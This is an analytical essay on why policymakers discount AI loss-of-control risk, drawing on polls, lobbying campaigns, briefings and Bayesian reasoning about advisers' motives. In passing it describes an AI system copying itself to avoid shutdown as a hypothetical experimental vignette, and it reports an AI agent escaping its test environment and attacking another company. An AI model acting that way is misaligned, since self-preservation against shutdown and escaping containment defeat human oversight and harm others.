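Oreskes has since extended the comparison to AI. *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, the Center for Humane Technology's presentation of the same interview, describes a corporate "playbook" for manufacturing doubt and discusses what it means for AI. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence that smoking kills was overwhelming by the time the physicists wrote about tobacco, whereas doubt about loss of control exists without anyone manufacturing it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, also objects that AI companies publicize future risks, whereas tobacco companies denied present ones.

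The parallel is more useful for understanding advisers than companies. A cabinet minister who knows little about AI and has no strong feelings about compute limits may ask a trusted adviser. If that adviser thinks a slowdown would be a disaster, and therefore judges the danger to be smaller, the minister can end up adopting the adviser's bias. A few such advisers in influential positions would be enough to bias a government's view of the risk.

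### Whose aversion matters

The American public does not seem to share this aversion. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey that mentioned a drawback of regulation in the question. Later polls asked about the pace of development or about regulation in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the government's record, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) breaks down the Associated Press poll by party. The AI Policy Institute polled the public on specific restrictions.

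| Poll | Sample | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Government should keep its safety and security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 84% | 83% |
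| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than mandatory guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

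The Gallup question is the most informative because respondents had to accept slower development to choose safety rules, and about eight in ten did. Most also cared about the race, with 79% in the same survey saying it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But the question didn't specify how much slower development would be, and someone who would accept a month's delay might not accept five years.

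The AI Policy Institute's results depend a good deal on wording. Some 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems to guardrails. The two proposals are similar, since the ban was to last only until research had shown such systems to be safe. However, the ban would start sooner, because it covered anything more powerful than today's AI, and respondents could choose guardrails instead. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which may have raised the 82% figure. Most voters would choose a ban over no regulation, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets this as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. That seems right, since few choose the ban when guardrails are an option.

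The institute used an online panel that people volunteer to join, while the Annenberg and Associated Press polls used panels built by random sampling. The Republican majorities in those two polls were well below the 83% who agreed with the institute's statement about smarter-than-human AI, though the questions differed. The true figure behind the Associated Press poll's 54% could be close to half, since the margin of error for Republicans alone is wider than the 2.9 points for the whole sample. Even so, these numbers would probably be lower if ordinary Republicans felt about slowing AI the way they feel about emission limits. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system.

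If most people can accept the remedy, they have little motive to deny the problem, so the argument has to rest on officials and their advisers. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, which covered an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, called the gap between public opinion and the policy debate in Washington "striking", with many figures in the new administration favouring deregulation.

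Lundgren and Tallberg offer a hint that people nearer to power weigh safety against innovation differently. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did, and they more strongly preferred government authority to company self-regulation. Perhaps they accept regulation but place more value on AI's potential benefits. However, they are not officials, and the survey measured policy preferences rather than how likely respondents think a disaster is.

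Officials might also resist a slowdown without changing their beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues note that several super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, intend to help elect legislators inclined to avoid AI regulation. A legislator who wins that way may have held the same opinions for years. Voters put little pressure on legislators to regulate AI. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Politicians who can ignore a danger without losing many votes have less need to stop believing in it.

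The heads of the leading AI companies are harder for this account to explain. Kay predicts that people deny a problem more when its remedy threatens them more, and a slowdown would interrupt these executives' main business, so they should be among the firmest deniers. Yet many of them "explicitly acknowledge the danger", as If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out. That page is an online supplement to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, so its writers have no wish to flatter the companies. Perhaps these executives know too much about their own models to deny the risk, but that explanation lends considerable support to the rival view that officials doubt the danger because they lack information.

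### Predictions that would separate this view from its rivals

If solution aversion applies to AI, a person should think loss of control less likely when the warning comes with a proposal to slow development. Because reading one version of a warning could affect how someone judges another, researchers would compare randomly assigned groups. Each group would read the same account of an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown, followed by no remedy, a proposal for closer monitoring, or a proposal for a two-year moratorium. Participants would then estimate the chance that, within ten years, people will be unable to stop an AI system that is doing serious harm. Solution aversion should make estimates lower with the moratorium than with no remedy. Including a version with no remedy would let researchers distinguish aversion to the moratorium from attraction to monitoring, which the climate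 experiment could not do.

If officials merely lack information, the proposed remedy should not affect their estimates of the risk, since every group has the same evidence. If they treat the remedy as a fair reason for caution, they may demand more proof before supporting a moratorium, but their estimates should not change. If they see such warnings as industry advertising, their estimates should depend more on whether a company issued the warning than on the proposed remedy. The proposal should come from someone who had no part in the warning, because a sensible reader may trust a warning less when the person giving it already wanted a moratorium.

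An experiment like this would need about 385 officials in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who think the danger is serious. Together, the two groups would outnumber the members of the United States Congress. Local legislators and civil servants are easier to recruit, though fewer of them have a stake in frontier AI.

Researchers could also swap the remedies. They would tell one group of officials that bioweapons call for a moratorium on frontier development and that loss of control calls only for monitoring, and give another group the usual pairing. If officials find misuse more believable because they dislike a slowdown, swapping the remedies should shrink or even reverse the difference. If the reason is that a human villain is easier to picture, or that the evidence for misuse is better, most of the difference should remain.

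If solution aversion drives disbelief outside experiments too, disbelief should be greatest where people would lose most from a slowdown. Officials in a country with no frontier AI company and no prospect of one should find loss of control easier to believe than officials in Washington or Beijing. If disbelief came from a lack of information, the reverse should be true, since governments close to the AI companies see the most evidence. Comparing countries is a much weaker test than an experiment because they differ in so many other ways, and public opinion already fits the solution-aversion prediction poorly. Lundgren and Tallberg found no statistically significant preference for safety over innovation in China, as the prediction implies, but the American preference for safety was among the strongest of the seven countries they studied.

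## The case that officials lack information and visible evidence

Officials can discount a warning because of its remedy only if they have heard the warning. If most officials have never had the danger explained to them, solution aversion has had little chance to affect what they think, and lack of information is enough to explain why they ignore the danger. The heads of AI companies acknowledge the danger and know what their models can do, whereas a transport minister may have seen only a few headlines.

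Other officials have heard the argument but find it far-fetched because they have seen nothing like what it describes. An example would help them more than a briefing. In either case, belief should rise once officials get the explanation or example they lacked, even if the proposed remedy stays the same.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan for lobbying lawmakers, holds a strong form of this view. He wrote in February 2026 that most policymakers had not heard of superintelligence, the possibility that it could cause human extinction, or what preventing that would take. He divides lobbying into getting politicians' attention, informing them, persuading them to care and helping them to act. In his experience, persuading them is "literally the easiest step", since politicians want to stay alive like everyone else. Specialists in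 AI policy had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and binding regulation, and some advised him to stick to current issues.

ControlAI ignored the advice. Its staff emailed lawmakers they did not know, met those who agreed to a briefing, explained the risk of extinction and asked them to support a public statement. Alfour's tally of more than 150 lawmakers briefed and 112 supporters comes from this work. ControlAI also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

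Signers of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement mentions extinction only in its opening sentence, which reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. A lawmaker could sign without having any view on how likely extinction is, because the sentence accurately reports what others have said.

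The remedy is also much milder than a halt. The statement credits specialised AI with boosting growth and public services, and it asks for regulation that the government had already promised. ControlAI calls its own draft law a "surgical AI Bill". A lawmaker who strongly opposed a moratorium could comfortably sign the statement, so a believer in solution aversion could say the campaign worked because it attached the warning to an acceptable remedy. Some lawmakers did consider a stronger remedy. Alfour credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, on extinction risk and a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

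British lawmakers have less to lose from a slowdown than American ones. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, describing Britain as "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". She wants serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. She can ask for both because the companies a restriction would hurt most are largely foreign. Solution aversion therefore predicts that British lawmakers will be fairly receptive to warnings about AI risks. The view that they lacked information predicts the same.

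ControlAI's work in Washington should be more revealing than its work in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), which compares the group with other British campaigns, reports that the equivalent of about one full-time employee had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in roughly nine months. If American legislators sign as readily as British ones despite having much more at stake, solution aversion will look less plausible.

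### How much a signature shows

Readers of Alfour's post disputed the value of the signatures. One counted only 35 signers from the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. This reader also looked up what five randomly chosen signers had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. The reader found nothing from the other four, or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres' effect on the climate. Some 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about harmful chatbots that did not mention superintelligence, so it may not be very hard to find 35 who will sign something critical of AI.

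Alfour replied that he wanted to show that experts had been wrong to think politicians could not hear about extinction and binding regulation, not to report on the campaign's effectiveness. He pointed to the briefings and the debates in the Lords. The debates did not impress the reader, since the Lords have little power and discuss several subjects every working day. Alfour seems right on his narrower point, because more than a hundred lawmakers heard about extinction and then put their names to a document that mentions it.

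By early May 2026, the campaign had grown to 125 signers by lgonza's count. Of these, 93 were in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which implies about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They found that the campaign was among the fastest of the nine they compared at signing up lawmakers, with only about three staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, signed up lawmakers at roughly half the rate. However, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law signed up 412 MPs and got the law within three and a half years.

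Among lawmakers who did not already support the campaign, lgonza puts the share who signed after a meeting at about 48.5%. Dividing Alfour's 112 supporters by his 150 briefings gives about three-quarters, but that overstates how many were persuaded by having the danger explained to them, because some politicians signed by email or before their meeting had started.

That is still a high rate for a small group with no contacts in Parliament. But lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are presumably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and at least one signer, the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, was not new to it. Alfour's explanation also does not easily account for the half who heard the briefing and did not sign, because they no longer lacked information. They may have disliked the remedy, doubted the argument, or generally avoided signing things.

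Another reader distinguished "fake" political acts from "real" ones. The reader's example of a fake act was a politician who knows a little about a subject signing a vague statement on it. A real act would be passing a law that prevents companies from making a lot of money, which the reader thought politicians would do only if they accepted the worldview behind it. Alfour answered that such statements already exist but such laws do not, so the reader's theory had not yet been tested much. He said he was trying to build a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last.

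In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs took one such step by proposing an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement by May, though an amendment usually has more supporters than sponsors. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

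Support for action can fall as the remedy becomes more burdensome, even if belief in the risk does not. One commenter on Alfour's post found the arguments for catastrophe quite solid, but hated the controls on hardware, software and possibly privacy that stopping AI would require, and so could not feel much enthusiasm for the cause. The commenter had some doubts about the arguments, but attributed them to the number of people who find the whole idea absurd. People are often wrong about why they believe things, but by this commenter's own account, disliking the remedy reduced their willingness to act and had little effect on their belief.

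### What policymakers have already heard

In mid-2026, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, published an account of two years of meetings in Europe and at international institutions. In the typical meeting, the senior policymaker had never discussed the danger before. The head of CeSIA estimated that at least a third of policymakers at international forums had never discussed it. Some people in charge of AI for their governments did not know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

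By this account, officials lack information partly because almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely about extreme risks in private are vague about them in public. CeSIA itself removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional. About ten organizations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation, which CeSIA declined to sign. The submission named no specific risk because the organizations feared that officials who disagreed would stop reading.

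Officials also hear much more from companies than from anyone else. In British government disclosures for late 2024 and 2025, lgonza found that industry outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one in meetings about AI at the science ministry. Company representatives may mention the dangers of AI, though, as their chief executives sometimes do.

The head of CeSIA warns readers to discount the argument because the organization exists to hold such meetings. The estimates are also one person's impressions. Still, officials who had never discussed the danger can't have rejected it because they disliked the idea of a moratorium, unless they avoided the subject because they guessed it would lead to one.

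Alfour and the head of CeSIA disagree about persuasion. The head of CeSIA cites research on doorstep canvassing in which ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of public opinion to about the 53rd percentile. On this evidence, half an hour with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. If so, an official who seems unchanged after a briefing is reacting as people do on most subjects, and aversion to the remedy may not be the reason.

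Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, formed a different impression at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. In *The Moving and the Still*, he writes that AI policymakers around the world mostly know that others are asking what superintelligence would mean, but deny that the question matters. At the summit he kept hearing that frontier progress was levelling off, small models were catching up, and the winners would be whoever spread modest AI systems fastest.

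Ball offers two reasons for this denial. Superintelligence may upend these officials' countries and plans, so they find it more comfortable to think it isn't coming. Many of them also reject artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because they regard it as an American imperialist idea.

Ball describes motivated reasoning, but it is hardly solution aversion. By his account, the officials dislike what superintelligence would do to their countries and distrust the Americans who predict it. Neither reason concerns slowing AI development. Ball urged these countries to adopt frontier AI quickly, which is nearly the opposite of a moratorium, and the officials still responded with denial. A government that wants to be independent of American technology may dislike that remedy too, but its objection would be to depending on American companies, so tying loss-of-control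 warnings less closely to a slowdown would not help.

Ball and the head of CeSIA may both be right. An official can know that some Americans worry about superintelligence without ever having heard the argument in full. Ball thinks he and his co-author, who brought a report to Delhi, changed at least some minds, and the head of CeSIA sees this as a reason for more briefings. The claims Ball kept hearing are factual, so evidence can correct them. If officials immediately find another reason to dismiss the subject after learning that progress has not levelled off, that would support Ball. If they instead ask what their government should do, they probably just lacked information.

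### A real incident and a change of mind

Three tests on members of the public bear on whether information or examples change minds.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record how they feel about a script while they listen to it. This script moved from present problems, such as lost jobs, to future catastrophes, and then proposed six measures:

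- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reporting of incidents by AI companies
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- a greater say for citizens over data centres

In July, the script based its case for catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the conservatives who doubted the danger probably didn't doubt it because they disliked the remedies in the script.

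This counts against solution aversion, although none of the six measures would cap or pause frontier development. Conservatives were also warier of "more regulation" in general than of particular measures, because they distrusted bureaucracy. A script that ended with a proposal for a two-year halt might have produced more doubt about the danger.

Between the two rounds, details emerged of an AI agent that had escaped from its test environment and attacked another company. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the script with this story. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering. The firm reports no change to the six measures, so belief seems to have risen while the remedies stayed the same. This would be expected if people had lacked a visible example, but it is also consistent with solution aversion, since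 strong evidence can persuade even people who dislike the remedy.

Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and its summary gives no percentages. The August script also differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it no longer relied on three executives whom conservatives may have distrusted. The incident may have convinced participants, or it may have helped that the warning no longer came from people who sell AI.

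The head of CeSIA is less hopeful about incidents. In 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos, an AI model with advanced hacking abilities, was too dangerous for general release. In CeSIA's meetings with ministers' staff, this raised interest only in cyberattacks, and some people asked whether it was just hype. Mythos was mainly evidence about cyberattacks, so the staff may simply have drawn the obvious conclusion. Solution aversion could also explain why they accepted a danger of misuse but ignored loss of control.

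The head of CeSIA argues that an event changes minds only if people already know what it would mean. Engagious's participants had a script that explained this to them, but outside a focus group, many people would not have noticed the story. Berger told Ahmed she could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find it.

### Which messages make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to find which would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times on average, and had to choose between messages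 instead of calling them all important.

Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk did worst. Social Change Lab, a British research group, also found that extinction was the least mobilizing harm in a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026.

The ranking resembles the pattern solution aversion is supposed to explain, because weapons, which are closer to misuse, did better than existential risk. But the messages may not have mentioned remedies. The one Trippenbach and colleagues quote in their text, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, mentions no remedy. If the messages about existential risk were similar, respondents could have reacted to a slowdown only if they thought of it themselves. They also considered the same sorts of action for every theme, so a general dislike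 of regulating AI should have hurt all six.

The test also did not measure belief. A respondent who thought extinction quite likely could still have rated those messages least compelling, perhaps because a petition seems too weak a response to extinction. Besides the fear of death, Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth and their lack of any personal experience comparable to a runaway AI. Both of these causes suggest that people need a better explanation or a more concrete example. But the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates for AI.

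### A talk on a book that calls for a halt

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did measure belief. Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

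About 180 people attended the event, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 who completed an anonymous survey both before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterward, 29 people gave a higher estimate, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

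| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most, as one would expect if lack of information had kept belief low. But there was no control group, and some people may have given higher answers out of politeness to the speaker or because they had just spent an hour thinking about catastrophe. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

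The rise in belief is weak evidence about officials who dread a slowdown. If a disliked remedy makes a danger harder to believe, a book that demands a halt should have trouble convincing people who dislike the idea, but the audience probably included few of them. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023.

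Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Without that instruction, someone who expected governments to step in might have given a low estimate despite thinking the technology very dangerous. A survey of officials would need a similar instruction, since they would be the ones intervening.

One result fits poorly with the view that officials merely lack information. Before the talk, people who already knew a lot about the danger did not give significantly higher estimates than people who knew little. If learning about the argument raises belief permanently, the well-informed people should have arrived more worried. Perhaps only newcomers who were already alarmed chose to attend, which would hide the difference. Or perhaps the effect fades as people hear objections. The experts' answers would fit that explanation,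 but only two of the ten changed their estimates. An official who has worked on AI for several years is probably more like the well-informed attendees than the newcomers.

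## The case that a remedy can be a fair reason for doubt

An official who has heard the whole argument about loss of control may still have good reasons to doubt it, and some of them may involve the remedy. If a doctor recommends a year of gruelling treatment at a clinic the doctor owns, the diagnosis could well be correct, but the patient has more reason to want a second opinion than if the doctor had nothing to gain.

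Dislike of a remedy is not evidence about the danger. A senator who lowers his estimate of the danger because he wants to protect jobs in his state from a moratorium is making an error, since those jobs have no bearing on whether an AI system could copy itself to outside servers. He makes no error if he learns from the proposed moratorium that the person warning him has a motive to exaggerate, and trusts the warning less. He also makes no error if he keeps his estimate and decides that the moratorium would eliminate too many jobs. In all three cases, he might tell a reporter that he isn't convinced.

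### What an official can learn from the remedy

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is serious, and then an adviser warns her about it. An honest adviser would have a 90% chance of giving the warning if the risk is serious and a 10% chance if it isn't. But some advisers want the remedy anyway, and would have a 90% chance of warning her in either case. The official doesn't know which kind of adviser this is.

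If she faced this situation 1,000 times, the risk would be serious in 200 cases, and she would hear a warning in 180 of them, whichever kind of adviser she had. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser wants the remedy whether or not the risk is serious, then 720 of the 800 cases without a serious risk involve honest advisers and 80 involve advisers who want the remedy. Each group gives 72 false alarms, so 180 of the 324 warnings are correct, and a warning should raise her belief that the risk is serious to about 56%. If she instead thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser wants the remedy, she should expect 464 false alarms, and a warning should raise her belief only to about 28%.

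| Chance that the adviser wants the remedy anyway | Correct warnings | False alarms | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10% | 180 | 144 | 56% |
| 60% | 180 | 464 | 28% |
| 100% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

These figures follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and involve no wishful thinking. Now suppose the official's suspicion of the adviser is 10% if he recommends closer monitoring and 60% if he recommends a moratorium. Her belief in the risk will then be half as high after the second recommendation as after the first, even if she has no objection to moratoriums. Something similar may have happened in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. A Republican could have taken the call for emission limits as a sign that an environmentalist was behind the statement, and so doubted that it reported the science fairly.

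Someone who wants a moratorium because she has concluded that AI may escape human control is an honest adviser in this example, since she probably wouldn't have given the warning if she had found the risk to be minor. The suspicion properly applies to people who would want slower AI development anyway, even if the machines were perfectly obedient, such as an illustrator losing work to image generators or a resident who doesn't want a data centre next door. An official who assumes that everyone in favour of a moratorium is like this is too suspicious. Her own dislike of the moratorium may be the reason, in which case solution aversion has affected her opinion of the adviser, and through it her belief in the risk.

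Still, experienced officials have grounds for some suspicion. The American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda in Washington, found that people often have a solution before they have a problem. His 1984 book, quoted in Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), *Multiple streams analysis*, describes advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" until a problem comes along that they can attach them to. Political scientists call such advocates policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe them as people who invest time, energy and resources in changing policy and try to show that their preferred solution fits a current problem.

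Suspicion can at most lead the official to disregard a warning, which leaves her belief at the 20% she started with. She needs some other justification for thinking the danger less likely after hearing the warning. Druckman and McGrath (2018) describe one in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. A listener who thinks that a speaker knows the truth but has opposing interests may reasonably conclude the opposite of what the speaker says. That would seldom make sense for loss of control, because the official would have to think that campaigners are more likely to give the warning when they know the danger is small.

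Several warnings can overcome suspicion if they are independent. Suppose the official hears from five advisers and puts a 60% chance on each of them wanting the remedy anyway. If their motives and judgments are unrelated, five warnings should raise her belief to about 69%, the same level as one warning from an adviser she trusted completely. If the five belong to the same campaign, so that either all of them want the remedy anyway or none does, her belief should rise only to about 29%. The head of CeSIA advises that officials should hear the message from independent people, and that advice is therefore sound even if officials reason perfectly well.

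A warning is more convincing from an adviser who would lose from the remedy than from one who would gain. If he dislikes the remedy so much that he would give a warning only 50% of the time when the risk is serious and 1% of the time when it isn't, his warning should raise the official's belief that the risk is serious from 20% to about 93%. Druckman and McGrath similarly note that a source can gain credibility with an audience by saying the opposite of what the audience expects. This seems to imply that the heads of AI companies should be very persuasive when they warn about AI, although critics accuse them of doing so out of self-interest.

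### Experiments that change trust as well as motive

Psychologists often infer motivated reasoning when people respond differently to the same evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experiments often cannot support this inference. In one, everyone reads about a study that used the same methods, but the researchers tell some participants that it reached a conclusion their side likes and others that it reached one their side dislikes. In the other, everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary whether it is backed by people on the participant's own side or on the other side.

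These experiments work only if the researchers change nothing relevant except how much participants want to accept the information. Tappin and colleagues argue that the researchers often change other things that affect reasoning. For example, a Democrat who has found Republican politicians unreliable on health care has an ordinary reason to distrust a claim about hospitals that Republicans endorse. She may distrust it even if she wants it to be true.

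Campbell and Kay's experiments are open to the same objection, because the choice of remedy can affect how much participants trust the writer as well as how much they want the danger not to be real. The experiments don't show how much of the shift came from each. The objection is weaker for the air-pollution study, where the claims came from a well-known health charity. But a Republican with strong free-market convictions may still trust the charity less after reading its claims next to a proposal for more regulation.

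Druckman and McGrath similarly argue that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits equally well with people who want to know the truth but disagree about whom to trust. Climate scientists' findings have such obvious consequences for policy that some people may suspect the scientists of wanting the policy, and so trust them less. Druckman and McGrath conclude only that researchers have little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare.

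The distinction matters to anyone trying to persuade an official. If she doubts the messenger, someone she trusts more could give the same warning and propose the same moratorium. But if she is averse to the moratorium itself, proposing a different remedy will help much more than changing the messenger.

One way to separate the two is to change people's motives directly. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues on a 2007 American energy law. Participants read facts about the law, and some groups also learned that one party had endorsed it. Participants supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. But the endorsements made no difference when the researchers had told people to expect to justify their position. If party endorsements were just useful information, people trying harder to be right should have kept using them.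 But the experiment measured support for a law, so it doesn't show that the same instruction would change belief in a danger.

### Believing in a danger and leaving it alone

An official can also accept a warning in full and still give the danger a low priority. A remedy is worth adopting if:

probability × harm × share of harm averted > cost

Suppose a minister puts the chance of a loss-of-control disaster at 10% and the damage at $10 trillion. She thinks a two-year moratorium would avert only a fifth of the harm, partly because companies abroad would carry on. The moratorium is then worth 0.1 × $10 trillion × 0.2, or $200 billion. If it would cost $300 billion, she should reject it unless she raises her estimate of the chance of disaster above 15%. These numbers are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If she counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and set the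 harm a hundred times higher, the threshold would fall to 0.15%.

The cost of the remedy determines how sure the minister must be of the danger before she acts, but it shouldn't affect how likely she thinks the danger is. When she says that the evidence isn't good enough, she may mean that it doesn't justify a moratorium, just as a juror who votes to acquit may think that the defendant is probably guilty.

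The same reasoning applies to a minister's time. If she would do nothing about a danger whether its chance were 1% or 10%, she gains little from finding out which it is. Some political scientists think governments choose their problems in roughly this way. Wildavsky (2018) argued in *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, a chapter first published in 1979, that in policy analysis a problem "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution". A difficulty becomes a problem, he said, only if somebody can do something about it and the attempt is worthwhile. He regarded being unable to go to Mars, for example, as a longing and not a problem.

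In Kingdon's definition, which Knaggård (2013) quotes in *Framing the Problem*, conditions become problems when people come to believe that "we should do something about them". Cairney and Zahariadis take from his work the idea that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution exists.

If Wildavsky and Kingdon are right, governments might neglect loss of control even if no official was biased about it. A minister who hears only of a worldwide moratorium, and thinks other countries would never agree to it, may put the danger in the same category as going to Mars. Such officials would pay more attention if they heard of a cheap remedy that worked, but so would officials influenced by solution aversion. Paying more attention after the remedy changes is therefore a sign of bias only if officials' estimates of the danger also rise.

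A new remedy can change what someone believes about a risk for an innocent reason, which is that it leads them to look at the evidence. An official who becomes interested in monitoring AI systems, for example, will read about what those systems have done in tests, and may become more worried as a result.

Governments leave some problems alone without denying them. Onono, Brindis and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to generating political prioritization for adolescent sexual and reproductive health*, interviewed 14 people working on the subject in Kenya. They concluded that politicians were reluctant to act on existing data on the problem's severity because adolescents seemed to lack political power. Campaigners also could not agree on what to do about the problem. The researchers did not interview politicians, who might have given other reasons, but their explanation does not require politicians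 to have doubted the data.

People who give warnings therefore face a dilemma. If they propose a remedy, officials may suspect that they wanted it all along, and if they don't, officials may think nothing can be done. Knaggård's study of Swedish climate policy from 1975 to 2007 suggests a middle course. Scientists such as the meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close ties to the Social Democratic government, presented climate change as a problem that politicians could address by cutting emissions. Some of the people presenting it this way deliberately left recommending particular policies to others. Their account of the problem became widely accepted, although Knaggård also gives much of the credit to their access to policymakers. Someone warning about loss of control could similarly say that companies must be able to stop their systems, and leave open whether that requires a moratorium.

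### Dean Ball's case against early rules

Dean Ball, who blamed policymakers at the Delhi summit for denying that superintelligence matters, himself resists most proposals to govern AI. He spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what happens later and are hard to undo. He fears that governments will lock in "some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the future they wanted to avoid.

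One of Ball's examples is open-source AI. Open release may make it harder for a few enormous companies to dominate everyone else, so a rule that discouraged it could make their dominance more likely. But Ball also allows that open release may be a terrible idea, and thinks nobody knows enough yet to decide. Another example is AI that learns new skills as it works. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a much larger working memory, which would require little change to the rules, or by building models that continually alter themselves, which would pose different risks. Ball doesn't want governments to commit to rules before they know which approach developers will use.

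Ball supports some early measures. He thinks governments are right to prepare now for quantum computers, because computer scientists know that these machines could break existing encryption and what kind of encryption should replace it. He sees biosecurity and cybersecurity as similar but less clear-cut cases.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, replied that governments that wait for clarity may act too late, and that they could pass rules early and improve them with experience. Ball's own fears also suggest that waiting can make a bad arrangement hard to undo. He worries about an AI company worth $50 trillion, which would be harder to regulate than one that is still growing.

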